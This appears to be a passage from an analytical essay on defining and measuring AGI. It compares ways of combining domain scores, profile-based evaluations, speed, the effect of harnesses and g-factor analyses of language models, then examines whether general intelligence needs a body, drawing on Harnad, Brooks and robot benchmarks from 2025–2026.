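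Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the average and the geometric mean as two points on a continuous range of rules. For $n$ domains with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the combined score is

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The lower the exponent $p$, the less a high score can offset a low one. For a system with scores of 80 and 20, $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average, 50. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, so the geometric mean, 40, replaces it. At $p = -1$ the result is the harmonic mean, 32, and as $p$ falls further it approaches the lower score, 20.

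Fourati does not pick one value of $p$, but averages the results for all values from −1 to 1:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \mathrm{AGI}_p \, dp$$

AUC (area under the curve) measures what Fourati calls coherence, meaning adequate ability in every domain. The results below start from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
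| $p = 0.5$ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| $p = -0.5$ | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because the model scores zero on long-term memory storage. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number so that the formulas still work. The 16% fits a replacement of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. The tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25, so the missing memory storage multiplies the result by 0.25 instead of by zero. With a replacement a thousand times smaller, the 16% would become 8%. The coherence measure is much less sensitive to this choice, and a true zero would lower GPT-5's score only from 24% to about 22%.

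A zero in any domain still lowers the coherence measure drastically, because it removes nearly all of the contribution from negative values of $p$. A system that scored 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an average of 90% but a coherence of about 38%. Raising a score from zero has an equally large effect. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but coherence would rise from 24% to about 55%.

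Under strict rules, a model's score therefore depends heavily on how abilities are divided into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues score the storage and retrieval of long-term memories separately, and GPT-5 earned 0 points for storage and 4 for retrieval. If they had used a single memory domain worth 20 points, GPT-5 would have earned 4 out of 20 and its average would still be 57%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 49%. Finer divisions have the opposite effect. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within domains, GPT-5's auditory score drops from 60% to almost nothing, because the model earned no points for some narrower abilities, such as rhythm.

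Fourati supports the coherence measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer to those results than its plain average of 58% is. This is weak evidence because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are on different scales, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the plain average instead.

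The best rule depends on how real tasks combine abilities. If each task needed only one ability, a system that scored zero in one domain would fail only the tasks in that domain, and an average would be about right. If every task needed all ten abilities, a single zero would make the system useless. Real tasks are in between. Understanding a film takes sight, hearing and working memory, but writing a poem does not take hearing. GPT-5 could write, program and do mathematics without any long-term memory storage, so a total of zero understates what it could do.

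The same choice would determine how much a body matters. If physical skill were added as an eleventh domain, System A, the data-centre model with no body, might score zero on it and full marks on the other ten. Its average would then be 91%, which would make the lack of a body look like a minor defect, but its geometric mean would be zero. The results would be the same if the eleventh domain were energy efficiency and System A scored zero on that.

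### Profiles instead of a total

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's ten domain scores along with the total, while Burnell and colleagues do not propose a total. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting a habitual response). They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Their list has no separate faculties for school subjects, so language models' strengths make up less of it than of Hendrycks and colleagues' list. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do, but acknowledge that researchers still need to test this.

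The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a wide variety of tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private so that developers cannot train models on them, and an independent party audits the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, the testers calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty and estimate the uncertainty of each percentage. Some of this uncertainty arises because the system may give very different answers when testers repeat a task.

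A system might score below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties, above it on all of them, or at the 99th percentile on all of them. Burnell and colleagues do not specify which percentile would make a system AGI, but they hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. This in effect sets a minimum for each faculty.

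The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper are all hypothetical, because good tests do not yet exist for many of the abilities it lists. In March 2026 they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where they saw the largest gaps.

Burnell and colleagues compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education. For abilities that almost everyone has, such as following a conversation in a noisy room, this group is nearly the same as the skilled adults of the 2023 levels. The two groups differ greatly in medical knowledge, which Burnell and colleagues include under memory, so the same system could rank near the top of one and near the bottom of the other. Hendrycks and colleagues use a fixed standard, the "well-educated adult", rather than a sample of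 people. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier tests of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

In their 2026 paper on jagged profiles, Morris and colleagues treat a system's AGI level as a floor, with spikes of greater ability above it. This method is close to taking the lowest score, and is stricter than the 2023 requirement of reaching a level on "most" tasks. The imaginary system in the previous section has a floor of Emerging because it scored low on knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues want developers to publish the spikes as well, because a system with a low floor could still transform an industry, or be dangerous, if it were exceptionally good at the right few things.

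They also point out that a profile can cover things other than cognitive abilities. A profile of practical skills, such as coding or writing, would mean more to most users, but the list could be very long. One European database of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. A profile could instead cover the tasks people use AI for, but those change constantly. Cognitive abilities make a short and stable list, though researchers have not yet shown that these abilities predict how well a machine does real work.

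Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models do best where training data is plentiful, which may help explain why their profiles are so uneven. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers a more specific hypothesis, that some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour alone. A model that learns only from the products of human behaviour, such as text, would then be unlikely to acquire them. The paper proposes training models on data about how people think as well as on what they produce.

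### Speed and energy

*A Definition of AGI* bases a tenth of its score on speed, which it measures with ten tests worth one point each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned the points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none for the other seven tests, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Khoja and Hiscott add that GPT-5 is much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but slower at some tasks that involve sound, images or using a computer. GPT-5 also sometimes reasons at length about problems that hardly need it.

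Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, a model could gain points by moving to faster chips without changing its answers. That is a good reason to leave speed off a list of cognitive abilities, but speed still matters. A self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late has failed, and a system that needs six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that needs a minute. Speed also depends partly on thinking, since a better strategy can take fewer steps.

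Neither framework scores energy use. Scoring speed without energy can reward waste, because developers can often make a model faster by using more power. Suppose a model uses 10,000 joules to answer a question in ten seconds on a one-kilowatt computer. If it ran on eight such computers and answered in two seconds, it would do better on a speed test but use 16,000 joules, or 60% more energy.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider cost when defining "Replacement AI", a different kind of system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. They see affordability and physical work as important to AI's effect on the economy, but not as part of AGI.

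### Do the tests measure the same thing in a machine?

A psychologist can test someone's memory with a few lists and stories because people who are good at one kind of memory tend to be good at the others. Generalising from a few tasks is less safe with machines. GPT-5 scored all four points for recognising speech and two out of three for its voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgement or picking out the individual sounds in words, so its speech recognition would have been a poor guide to its other auditory abilities.

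A test may also measure different abilities in machines and in people. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete visual patterns, is supposed to measure reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each pattern instead of the picture. This suggests the models' low scores on the pictures reflect poor vision more than poor reasoning. Their vision is also improving. OpenAI's models went from 43.8% to 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark between May 2024 and August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%.

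Memory is a harder problem because a model can seem to remember last week's conversation if the software around it, the harness, feeds the old text back in. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the lack of a real long-term memory. They add that the method takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its built-in tools, and accept that the result then depends partly on the harness.

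The harness can make a large difference to a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that, according to the AGI Society, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score is a better measure of what Astra can accomplish, provided that customers get the same harness, while the lower one is better for comparing the model itself with others under equal conditions.

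In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) raises a more basic objection to how AI researchers use the word "general". Psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe the correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 language models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks, and treated each model as a person taking a set of tests. He then calculated how much of the variation in scores a single common factor could explain. The figure is usually 40% to 60% in people, but it was 90% for the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks.

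By that measure, language models have more general intelligence than people do. But Krakauer gives reasons to doubt that the factor found in models is the same as the one found in people. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which produces a correlation between abilities even if they are unrelated. The models also learn from much of the same text, and companies train them with the benchmarks in mind. He cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a common factor that explained 66% of the variation. They concluded that it reflected achievement, meaning what the models had learned, rather than intelligence.

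Krakauer also grouped the models by release date and compared them on four benchmarks. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that, when companies began to sell models trained to reason at length. Over the same period, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. This could mean that models are starting to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in recalling facts, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this.

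The 2023 Levels of AGI paper rated chatbots Competent at a few tasks and classified them as Emerging AGI. Krakauer's paper misreports this, stating that the framework rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as AGI at any level. The mistake doesn't affect his data. If his data are right about specialisation, a high score in one domain will become a weaker sign of ability in the others, and testers will have to measure more domains directly.

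## Whether general intelligence needs a body

The claim that general intelligence needs a body can be causal or constitutive. The causal claim is that a system cannot develop general intelligence unless it has, or once had, a body to learn with. The constitutive claim is that a body is part of what general intelligence is, so a system without one isn't generally intelligent, whatever it can do.

A generally intelligent system that had never had a body would refute the causal claim. The claim would also be weakened, though not refuted, if a bodiless system acquired an ability thought to depend on bodily experience.

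The constitutive claim is harder to test. If a machine without a body did everything a clever person can do at a desk, a supporter could still reply that it was good at tasks but not intelligent. No experiment can refute the claim if it is only a decision about how to use a word. A more substantial version is that some thinking happens partly in the body, as when people count on their fingers. If so, disconnecting the brain from the body should make that thinking worse, which an experiment could test. People who become paralysed can still reason, which is some evidence against the claim, although their bodies still send some signals to their brains.

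### How words get their meaning

The best-known argument for connecting AI to the physical world comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990). Harnad imagines learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers manage something similar with the help of world knowledge. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, because each definition would lead only to more meaningless symbols. He adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. The footnote is now more relevant than the dictionary example, because companies train language models on about that much text.

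Harnad's solution is to connect the most basic words to the senses. A learner sees many horses, picks out the features that distinguish them from other things, and attaches the word "horse" to those features. The word is then grounded, because its connection to horses does not depend on other words. The learner does the same with stripes. The learner can then be taught the word "zebra" with the description "a horse with stripes", and can recognise a zebra without having seen one before. Most of a language can be learned from descriptions in this way if a basic set of words is grounded.

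Harnad's 1990 proposal for grounding symbols requires less of a body than people often assume. It leaves out motor skills, though he expected them to matter as much as the senses. To find the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another, he suggested a neural network that learns from sensory images paired with names, much as companies now train models on captioned photographs. According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, Harnad rejected this comparison in 2024, arguing that adding pictures merely replaces a Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image one, because the model treats the images as more statistical patterns. But the network he proposed in 1990 also finds patterns in images. His test of success was whether a system could tell apart, identify and describe the real things its words refer to, and a model connected to a camera can take that test.

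Harnad also limits his argument, writing that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind. If ungrounded symbols produced all the performance AI researchers wanted, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suspected that they would fall short, especially in robotics and machine vision. Under a definition based on capabilities, such as the Levels of AGI framework, his argument is therefore a prediction about what ungrounded systems will be unable to do.

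### Learning by acting

The roboticist Rodney Brooks emphasized action more. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices without a central model of their surroundings. Each robot ran many simple processes in parallel, and each process connected sensing directly to movement. Brooks advised using the world as its own model, meaning that a robot can look when it needs to know where a chair is.

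This works well for chairs but is less helpful for planning next year's budget or proving a theorem, where there is nothing to look at. Brooks drew his lesson from insect-like robots with what he called very simple intelligence, which is a long way from general intelligence. A reply called *Intelligence without Robots* accepts his aim of building complete agents in real environments but argues that the agents need not be robots, because an operating system or a database is also a real environment and experiments there are cheaper.

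An experiment with kittens provides more direct evidence. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, describe how Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in an apparatus. One kitten walked around and pulled the other in a trolley, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked could guide their paws by sight, avoid an apparent cliff and blink at an approaching object.

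The kitten experiment is good causal evidence because the two groups differed mainly in whether they controlled what they saw. Both groups had bodies, so the result supports learning by acting and observing the consequences, which a software agent can also do. The experiment also concerns visual control of movement, which is a small part of general intelligence.

Hoffmann and Patni use the experiment to criticise how researchers train robots. Many robots learn from recordings made while a person operated them, so they never try out actions themselves. Hoffmann and Patni also think that embodiment means more than attaching a body to a brain, because an animal's body does some of the work its brain would otherwise have to do. The facets of a housefly's eye are closer together towards the front, which compensates for objects at the side sweeping past faster, so the same simple circuit can detect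 motion across the whole eye. Most robots run by large AI models have nothing comparable. A huge general-purpose model chooses among a few actions for a simple arm, and Hoffmann and Patni call the result "weakly embodied". They would probably describe System B, the data-centre model that controls a robot over a network, the same way. A definition of AGI that required a body would have to specify how much embodiment is enough.

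### Every agreed example has a body

Fellous and colleagues hypothesize that embodiment is necessary, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But all these agents also need food, and hardly anyone thinks that an AGI must eat, so a trait they share may not be necessary for general intelligence.

Researchers can't learn whether intelligence depends on a body from animals alone, because every animal has one and they would need to compare agents that have bodies with agents that don't. Even if intelligence didn't require a body, every mind that evolved would still have one, because natural selection acts on organisms that survive and reproduce.

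Restricting the list to agreed examples creates a further problem. It excludes language models because people disagree about them, so their absence cannot help settle that disagreement.

Some participants in the workshop behind the report make better arguments than a list of examples. The biologist Bing Brunton points out that an animal's brain receives information and affects the world only through its body, and that brain and body evolved together. The neuroscientist Joe Paton argues that intelligence evolved to control behaviour in complicated surroundings, which may explain why animals are quick, flexible and able to learn from little data. He asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" if it has never grasped anything. These arguments describe how a body could produce intelligence, but they describe only one way of producing it.

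Fellous and colleagues also suggest that a body may be key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. This is much closer to the constitutive claim. If language models already behave as a general intelligence would, that behaviour does not require a body, so the body must be needed for something else. They do not propose a test to distinguish actual from simulated general intelligence.

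In their survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) list embodiment among four problems that language models must solve to reach human-level intelligence. They describe it as "embodied sentience", the ability to have experiences and feel sensations. But having a body is different from having feelings. A warehouse robot has a body, and few people think it feels anything.

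The computer scientist Christopher Kanan, another workshop participant, would avoid the dispute by retiring the term AGI. He separates human-like AI, which he thinks needs continual learning and some form of embodiment, from systems that automate work, which he compares to the ship's computer in *Star Trek* and which, on his view, don't need a body.

### Grounding without a body

The main philosophical opposition comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. A chess program makes the same moves on any computer that can run it, and functionalists think intelligence is similar. They can accept the causal claim, since having a body might be the best way to learn, but they have little reason to accept the constitutive one. Michael Timothy Bennett disputes their starting point, arguing that nobody can judge software apart from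 the hardware that runs it, which a later section discusses.

Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan give the most explicit argument against requiring a body in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as whatever gives symbols a consistent meaning by connecting them to something outside themselves. They review five established definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's, and conclude that an agent with four properties would satisfy all five. They then consider what each property requires.

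1. **Motivation.** An agent must rank situations as better or worse. Symbols alone have no ranking, so the values must come from outside them, which requires grounding. Living things get their values from the need to survive, but survival is only one difficult goal among many.
2. **Prediction.** This needs neither grounding nor a body. Language models predict text well enough to pass Turing's imitation game, now usually called the Turing test.
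3. **Understanding cause and effect.** An agent must act and see what changes. Its environment needs consistent rules, but it can be digital.
4. **Learning from experience.** An agent needs a way to tell good results from bad ones, which grounding provides, and a way to improve. Programs have mastered chess and Go by trial and error without a body.

Three of the four properties require grounding and none requires a body, so Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires only grounding.

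They illustrate the conclusion with an imaginary language model that roams the internet. It uses files as memory, writes its own software tools and talks to a cooperative person, who sets it the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code or processing data, tracks which jobs pay best and does more of those. The person transfers money and gets past checks meant to block bots, but only on the agent's direct instructions, so all the ideas are the agent's own.

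The example makes the constitutive claim look implausible, because it would be odd to call such an agent unintelligent just because it had no body. It is a much weaker objection to the causal claim. Ma and Narayanan assume that someone has built an agent that matches the person's abilities, and the causal claim is about whether anyone could do that without giving the agent a body.

The weakest premise is that the four properties are sufficient for intelligence, at least if the conclusion is meant to cover general intelligence. A Go program has a goal, predicts what will happen on the board, learns which moves lead to which results and improves with experience. It seems to have all four properties, but it can only play Go. One of the five definitions, by Legg and Marcus Hutter, requires success in "a wide range of environments", whereas an agent could have the four properties in a single environment.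 The argument is therefore better at showing that some intelligence is possible without a body, which few people deny.

Ma and Narayanan think that a system could in principle learn physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects behave, from images and sound, but they concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn it. They answer that an agent in a digital world doesn't need physical intuition. That may be true of "intelligence" in their sense, but AGI usually has to match people on a wide range of tasks, and some of those involve objects. Hendrycks and colleagues ask a system to predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. If a system could in practice learn such things only through a body, the causal claim would be true of AGI for practical purposes. GPT-5 scored nine points out of ten for general knowledge, the domain that includes the bottle question,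 which suggests that a system can learn a good deal of physical intuition from text and images.

### Would a simulated body count?

Brunton and her collaborators are building a virtual fruit fly. They plan to connect a model of the fly's nervous system, based on a complete wiring diagram, to a model of its body in software that simulates physics. Fellous and colleagues would count the fly as embodied, because it has a shape and physical limits and can interact with the physics of its world. By Ma and Narayanan's definition it would have no body, because it is not present in physical space. (They are not entirely consistent about this. Their introduction treats virtual embodiment as a kind of embodiment.)

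If developers raised a generally intelligent creature inside a physics simulation, Fellous and colleagues could say that it fits their hypothesis because it has a body, while Ma and Narayanan could say that it proves them right because it has none. They would agree on the facts and disagree only about the meaning of "body". Their substantive disagreement is over the internet agent, which senses, acts and could keep a lasting identity in its files, but has no shape and operates in an environment without physics.

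Brooks would probably be dissatisfied with a simulated body, since a simulation is a model of the world and he wanted robots to use the world itself. Harnad would presumably judge a system trained in simulation by what it could do afterwards. If it had learned about horses there and could then identify real ones through a camera, it would pass that part of his test.

*What General Intelligence Requires* cites 2018 work in which researchers trained robot controllers in many simulations with randomly varied physics. The controllers still worked imperfectly on real robots, because no set of simulations captures everything about the real world. These omissions limit what a system can learn about physical objects through a simulated body, but they are not evidence that a simulated creature could not become intelligent.

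### Human concepts and human bodies

*What General Intelligence Requires*, by Subhomoy Bakshi, takes a position between the two sides. Bakshi finds strong evidence that human concepts develop from sensing and moving. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract ideas out of bodily ones. For example, people "grasp" an explanation, talk about time as movement through space, and think of "more" as "up", as when a pile grows. Bakshi also cites patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had lost access to the bodily signals that normally influence decisions. They could still reason logically but made systematically poor choices.

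Damasio's patients are the best evidence here for the constitutive claim, because losing bodily signals made part of their thinking worse. But their logic was intact, and the human brain evolved with those signals and may depend on them in a way that a machine would not.

Bakshi argues that embodied experience provides mental structures that a system cannot get from language alone, but he does not think that the evidence rules out general intelligence without a body. He admits that the case for requiring embodiment is weaker than the case for requiring symbol grounding or causal reasoning. He also treats grounding and embodiment as separate, as Ma and Narayanan do. A robot with faulty connections between its sensors and its concepts would have a body but poor grounding, and a system with non-biological sensors could have grounding without a biological body.

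Even the moderate claim goes further than the evidence for it. Lakoff and Johnson describe how people acquire concepts such as "more". To show that language cannot provide the same structures, one would have to find a task that a system trained only on language consistently fails, and then show that bodily experience fixes the failure.

Bakshi predicts that no single advance will improve a model's embodied and non-embodied skills in proportion within one generation. A model would refute this if its gains on robot benchmarks and on mathematics and logic benchmarks were within a factor of two of each other, with no special training for either. This test is flawed because a model that already scores 96% in mathematics can gain at most four points. If its robot score rose from 30% to 60%, the prediction would hold only because the mathematics score was already near its maximum. And if the two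 kinds of skill did improve separately, they would be different skills, but a system without a body could still be generally intelligent.

### What models without bodies have done

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, was whether certain quantities are much harder to calculate than others that look similar. The models had no bodies with which to pile up objects or move through space, yet they reasoned about quantity well enough to solve the problem.

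AI systems without bodies have done advanced mathematics, which weakens the claim that abstract concepts must grow out of a system's own bodily experience. It does not refute the claim, because mathematics is only one part of general intelligence and perhaps the part that depends least on a body.

Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, ran a small experiment that tested something closer to bodily skill. They had GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, drive a two-wheeled robot with a camera to find a toy penguin and touch it. They describe the model as trained on text and images, with no experience of real or simulated bodies. At each step, it received a new picture along with all the earlier pictures and its own earlier reasoning, then chose to move forward, reverse or turn.

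GPT-5.1 succeeded in four out of five trials. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg that it couldn't detect because it had no sense of touch. The model did worse when it had to knock the penguin over. It succeeded in two trials, found the penguin but failed to topple it in one, and never found it in the other two. It also steered inefficiently, often driving forward when the penguin was off to one side. It once lost sight of its target and went after a different penguin in the background.

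Some of the model's behaviour was more impressive than its scores. When a forward move took the penguin out of view, the model inferred that the penguin must be to its left and turned that way. After hitting the penguin, it backed up to check whether the penguin had fallen, and hit it again when it was still standing. Spinelli and Martins ran only ten trials with one model and report no comparison with a simpler program, which might also have managed the touching task. Still, the model had some understanding of how its movements would change what it saw, which it had not learned by moving.

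A supporter of the causal claim can reply that these models relied on other people's bodies. Humans wrote the text and took the photographs, and what they learned by moving and touching is part of what the models learned from. This is plausible, and neither the proofs nor the penguins count against it. But the claim then no longer implies that an AGI needs a body. It requires only that someone had one, and System A already meets that condition.

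None of these results affects the constitutive claim when it is a matter of definition. Its supporters can still say that a machine without a body is not intelligent, even if it proves theorems that no person could, but they would then have to accept that proving such theorems does not require intelligence.

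## Physical tasks as part of the test

A mind may not need a body, but AGI might if it has to match people at everything they do, including physical work such as cooking, bricklaying and nursing. Whether a system without a body can pass a test of AGI depends on whether the test includes such work, leaves it out or records it separately.

### Where the cognitive frameworks draw the line

Morris and colleagues count physical ability towards generality but do not require it, and they give little argument for this rule. They observe that researchers disagree about embodiment, that most definitions cover only non-physical tasks, and that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. But the lag could be a reason to include physical tasks, since a test that omits what machines do worst makes them look more general than they are. The rule is also awkward to apply. The "General" column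 of the framework's table covers only non-physical tasks, so a system that learned to cook would become more general in principle, but there would be nowhere in the table to record this.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a better reason for leaving out motor skill and touch, since their aim is to measure the mind. This meant cutting down the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. A 2018 account of the theory by Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote the definition of AGI, includes five broad abilities that have no domain among the ten:

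- tactile ability, such as recognising an object by feel
- kinaesthetic ability, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving
- olfactory ability, such as telling smells apart
- psychomotor ability, which covers dexterity, coordination, balance and strength
- psychomotor speed, or how quickly and fluidly a person can move

Some physical abilities, such as strength, are easy to leave out because they don't make a machine intelligent. But sight and hearing also depend on physical sensors, and Hendrycks and colleagues give them 20 points out of 100. They also award a point for moving a pointer quickly and accurately, and they test rhythm partly by asking a system to play or hum along to a beat. In practice, they include abilities that can be tested through a computer's screen, speakers and mouse and exclude the rest, which doesn't quite match the division between mental and physical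 abilities.

Burnell and colleagues include motor control in a single line, defining it as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators. They list it under action generation, beside using a computer and using tools. They mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature as useful for cooking or manufacturing, but don't develop them because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. They also don't specify how to combine the parts of "generation", which includes writing and speech as well as action, so whether a system without a body would fall short depends on the method testers choose. An average could let a system that writes superbly but has no body beat the human median, while a minimum for each part would not.

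They also separate carrying out an action from deciding which action to take. A robot that correctly identifies where a cup belongs but drops it on the way has failed at generation, not reasoning. Few robot tests report the two kinds of failure separately, so their results are hard to use as evidence about a mind.

### Coffee, cooking and five levels of robot

To pass Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to find the coffee maker, coffee, water and a mug in a home it has never seen, and work out which buttons to press. This is hard because the home is unfamiliar; a vending machine can make coffee, but it can't search a kitchen for what it needs.

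For the same reason, a robot barista does not pass the test by making a lot of coffee in one shop. In November 2026, six humanoid robots from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store and completed 1,730 tasks, including making 147 coffees, according to NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge*. When the cleaning robot unexpectedly met a full rubbish bin on its route, it turned aside, left the shop and did not return to its post.

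Marcus's cook test is harder. It could take place in any kitchen, and the cook has to chop, stir, judge when food is done and keep several dishes going at once. His other four tests need no robot: understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. If an AGI must pass all five, System A, the data-centre model with no body, fails because it cannot cook. If four are enough, it could still pass.

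Neither test specifies how many homes or kitchens a machine should try. A machine could make one pot of coffee by luck, and even ten successes in ten homes would be limited evidence, because a robot that failed in a quarter of all homes would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten.

For robots in general, there is a scale similar to the Levels of AGI. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, set aside the question of whether AGI needs a body and define a separate goal, "Embodied AGI". This is a robot or other embodied system that interacts much as people do and performs diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world at a human level. They judge progress towards it on four dimensions:

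- **Senses:** whether the robot can handle the full range of inputs, including speech, other sounds and touch, as well as images and text.
- **Humanlike cognition:** self-awareness, an understanding of social relationships, a memory for skills, and the ability to update memories with experience.
- **Real-time response:** whether the robot can react while things are changing. Most robots of 2025 took in a whole instruction before they began to act.
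- **Generalisation:** how far its skills extend to new places and new tasks.

| Level | What the robot does | Senses | Humanlike cognition | Real-time response | Generalises to | Added demand on the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One task, such as grasping | Some | No | No | New surroundings | Robust |
| L2 | Breaks an instruction into known actions, such as grasping and then cutting | Some | No | No | Similar tasks | Responsive |
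| L3 | Very different kinds of task, but not reliably new ones | All | No | Partly | Limited types of task | Full set of senses |
| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has not met before | All | Partly | Yes | Open-ended tasks | Accurate |
| L5 | Meets a wide spectrum of everyday human needs | All | Yes | Yes | Open-ended tasks | Safe |

On this scale, the coffee test is narrower than it looks. A robot built only to make coffee would pass at about L2 if it could combine a few known actions in any kitchen. The cook test requires more, but a specialist cook might still be useless at folding laundry. Passing either test would therefore not be enough for Embodied AGI, let alone AGI.

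Wang and Sun placed the robots of 2025 between L1 and L2. Their levels have no percentiles or pass marks, so two people could easily disagree about where a robot belongs. For example, L3 requires the full range of senses, but their description of it makes touch optional. They also require self-awareness at L5, so a robot could cook, clean and care for the elderly as well as any person and still not reach the top level. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, would judge the robot only by what it can do.

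### What robots could do in late 2026

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. According to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for later. Artificial Analysis then changed the room layout, lighting and other details for the scored attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

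Those successes were very uneven. Astra excelled at four tasks: steering through a warehouse without moving any packages, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If it succeeded in all ten attempts at each of these, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts (35%) at the other six tasks. None of the nine models got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack. They could lift a box onto a shelf, but only by pressing it between the robot's palms without closing its fingers.

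Because the layouts changed, this is some evidence about how the models perform in unfamiliar rooms, but not on unfamiliar tasks, since they had practised every one. A simulation also leaves out some of what goes wrong in a real home. Progress is fast. On the same test, counting partial credit, September's GPT-6 Astra averaged 46.1 points out of 100, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0.

Google DeepMind and the robot maker Apptronik had Apollo 2 humanoids, running the Gemini Robotics 2.5 model, work on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, a task called kitting. They succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind describes as a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). They also corrected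 gaps in the trays by themselves. That is a real advance on the large majority of industrial robots, which, as Epoch AI points out, follow scripted routines or are operated remotely by a person.

But kitting is one task, and the models had a few weeks of extra training before they went into the factory. The trial therefore shows that a humanoid can become reliable at a job it has trained for, though not how it would perform in a stranger's kitchen. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, said that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of tasks. The 96% result comes from favoring accuracy in a specific scenario.

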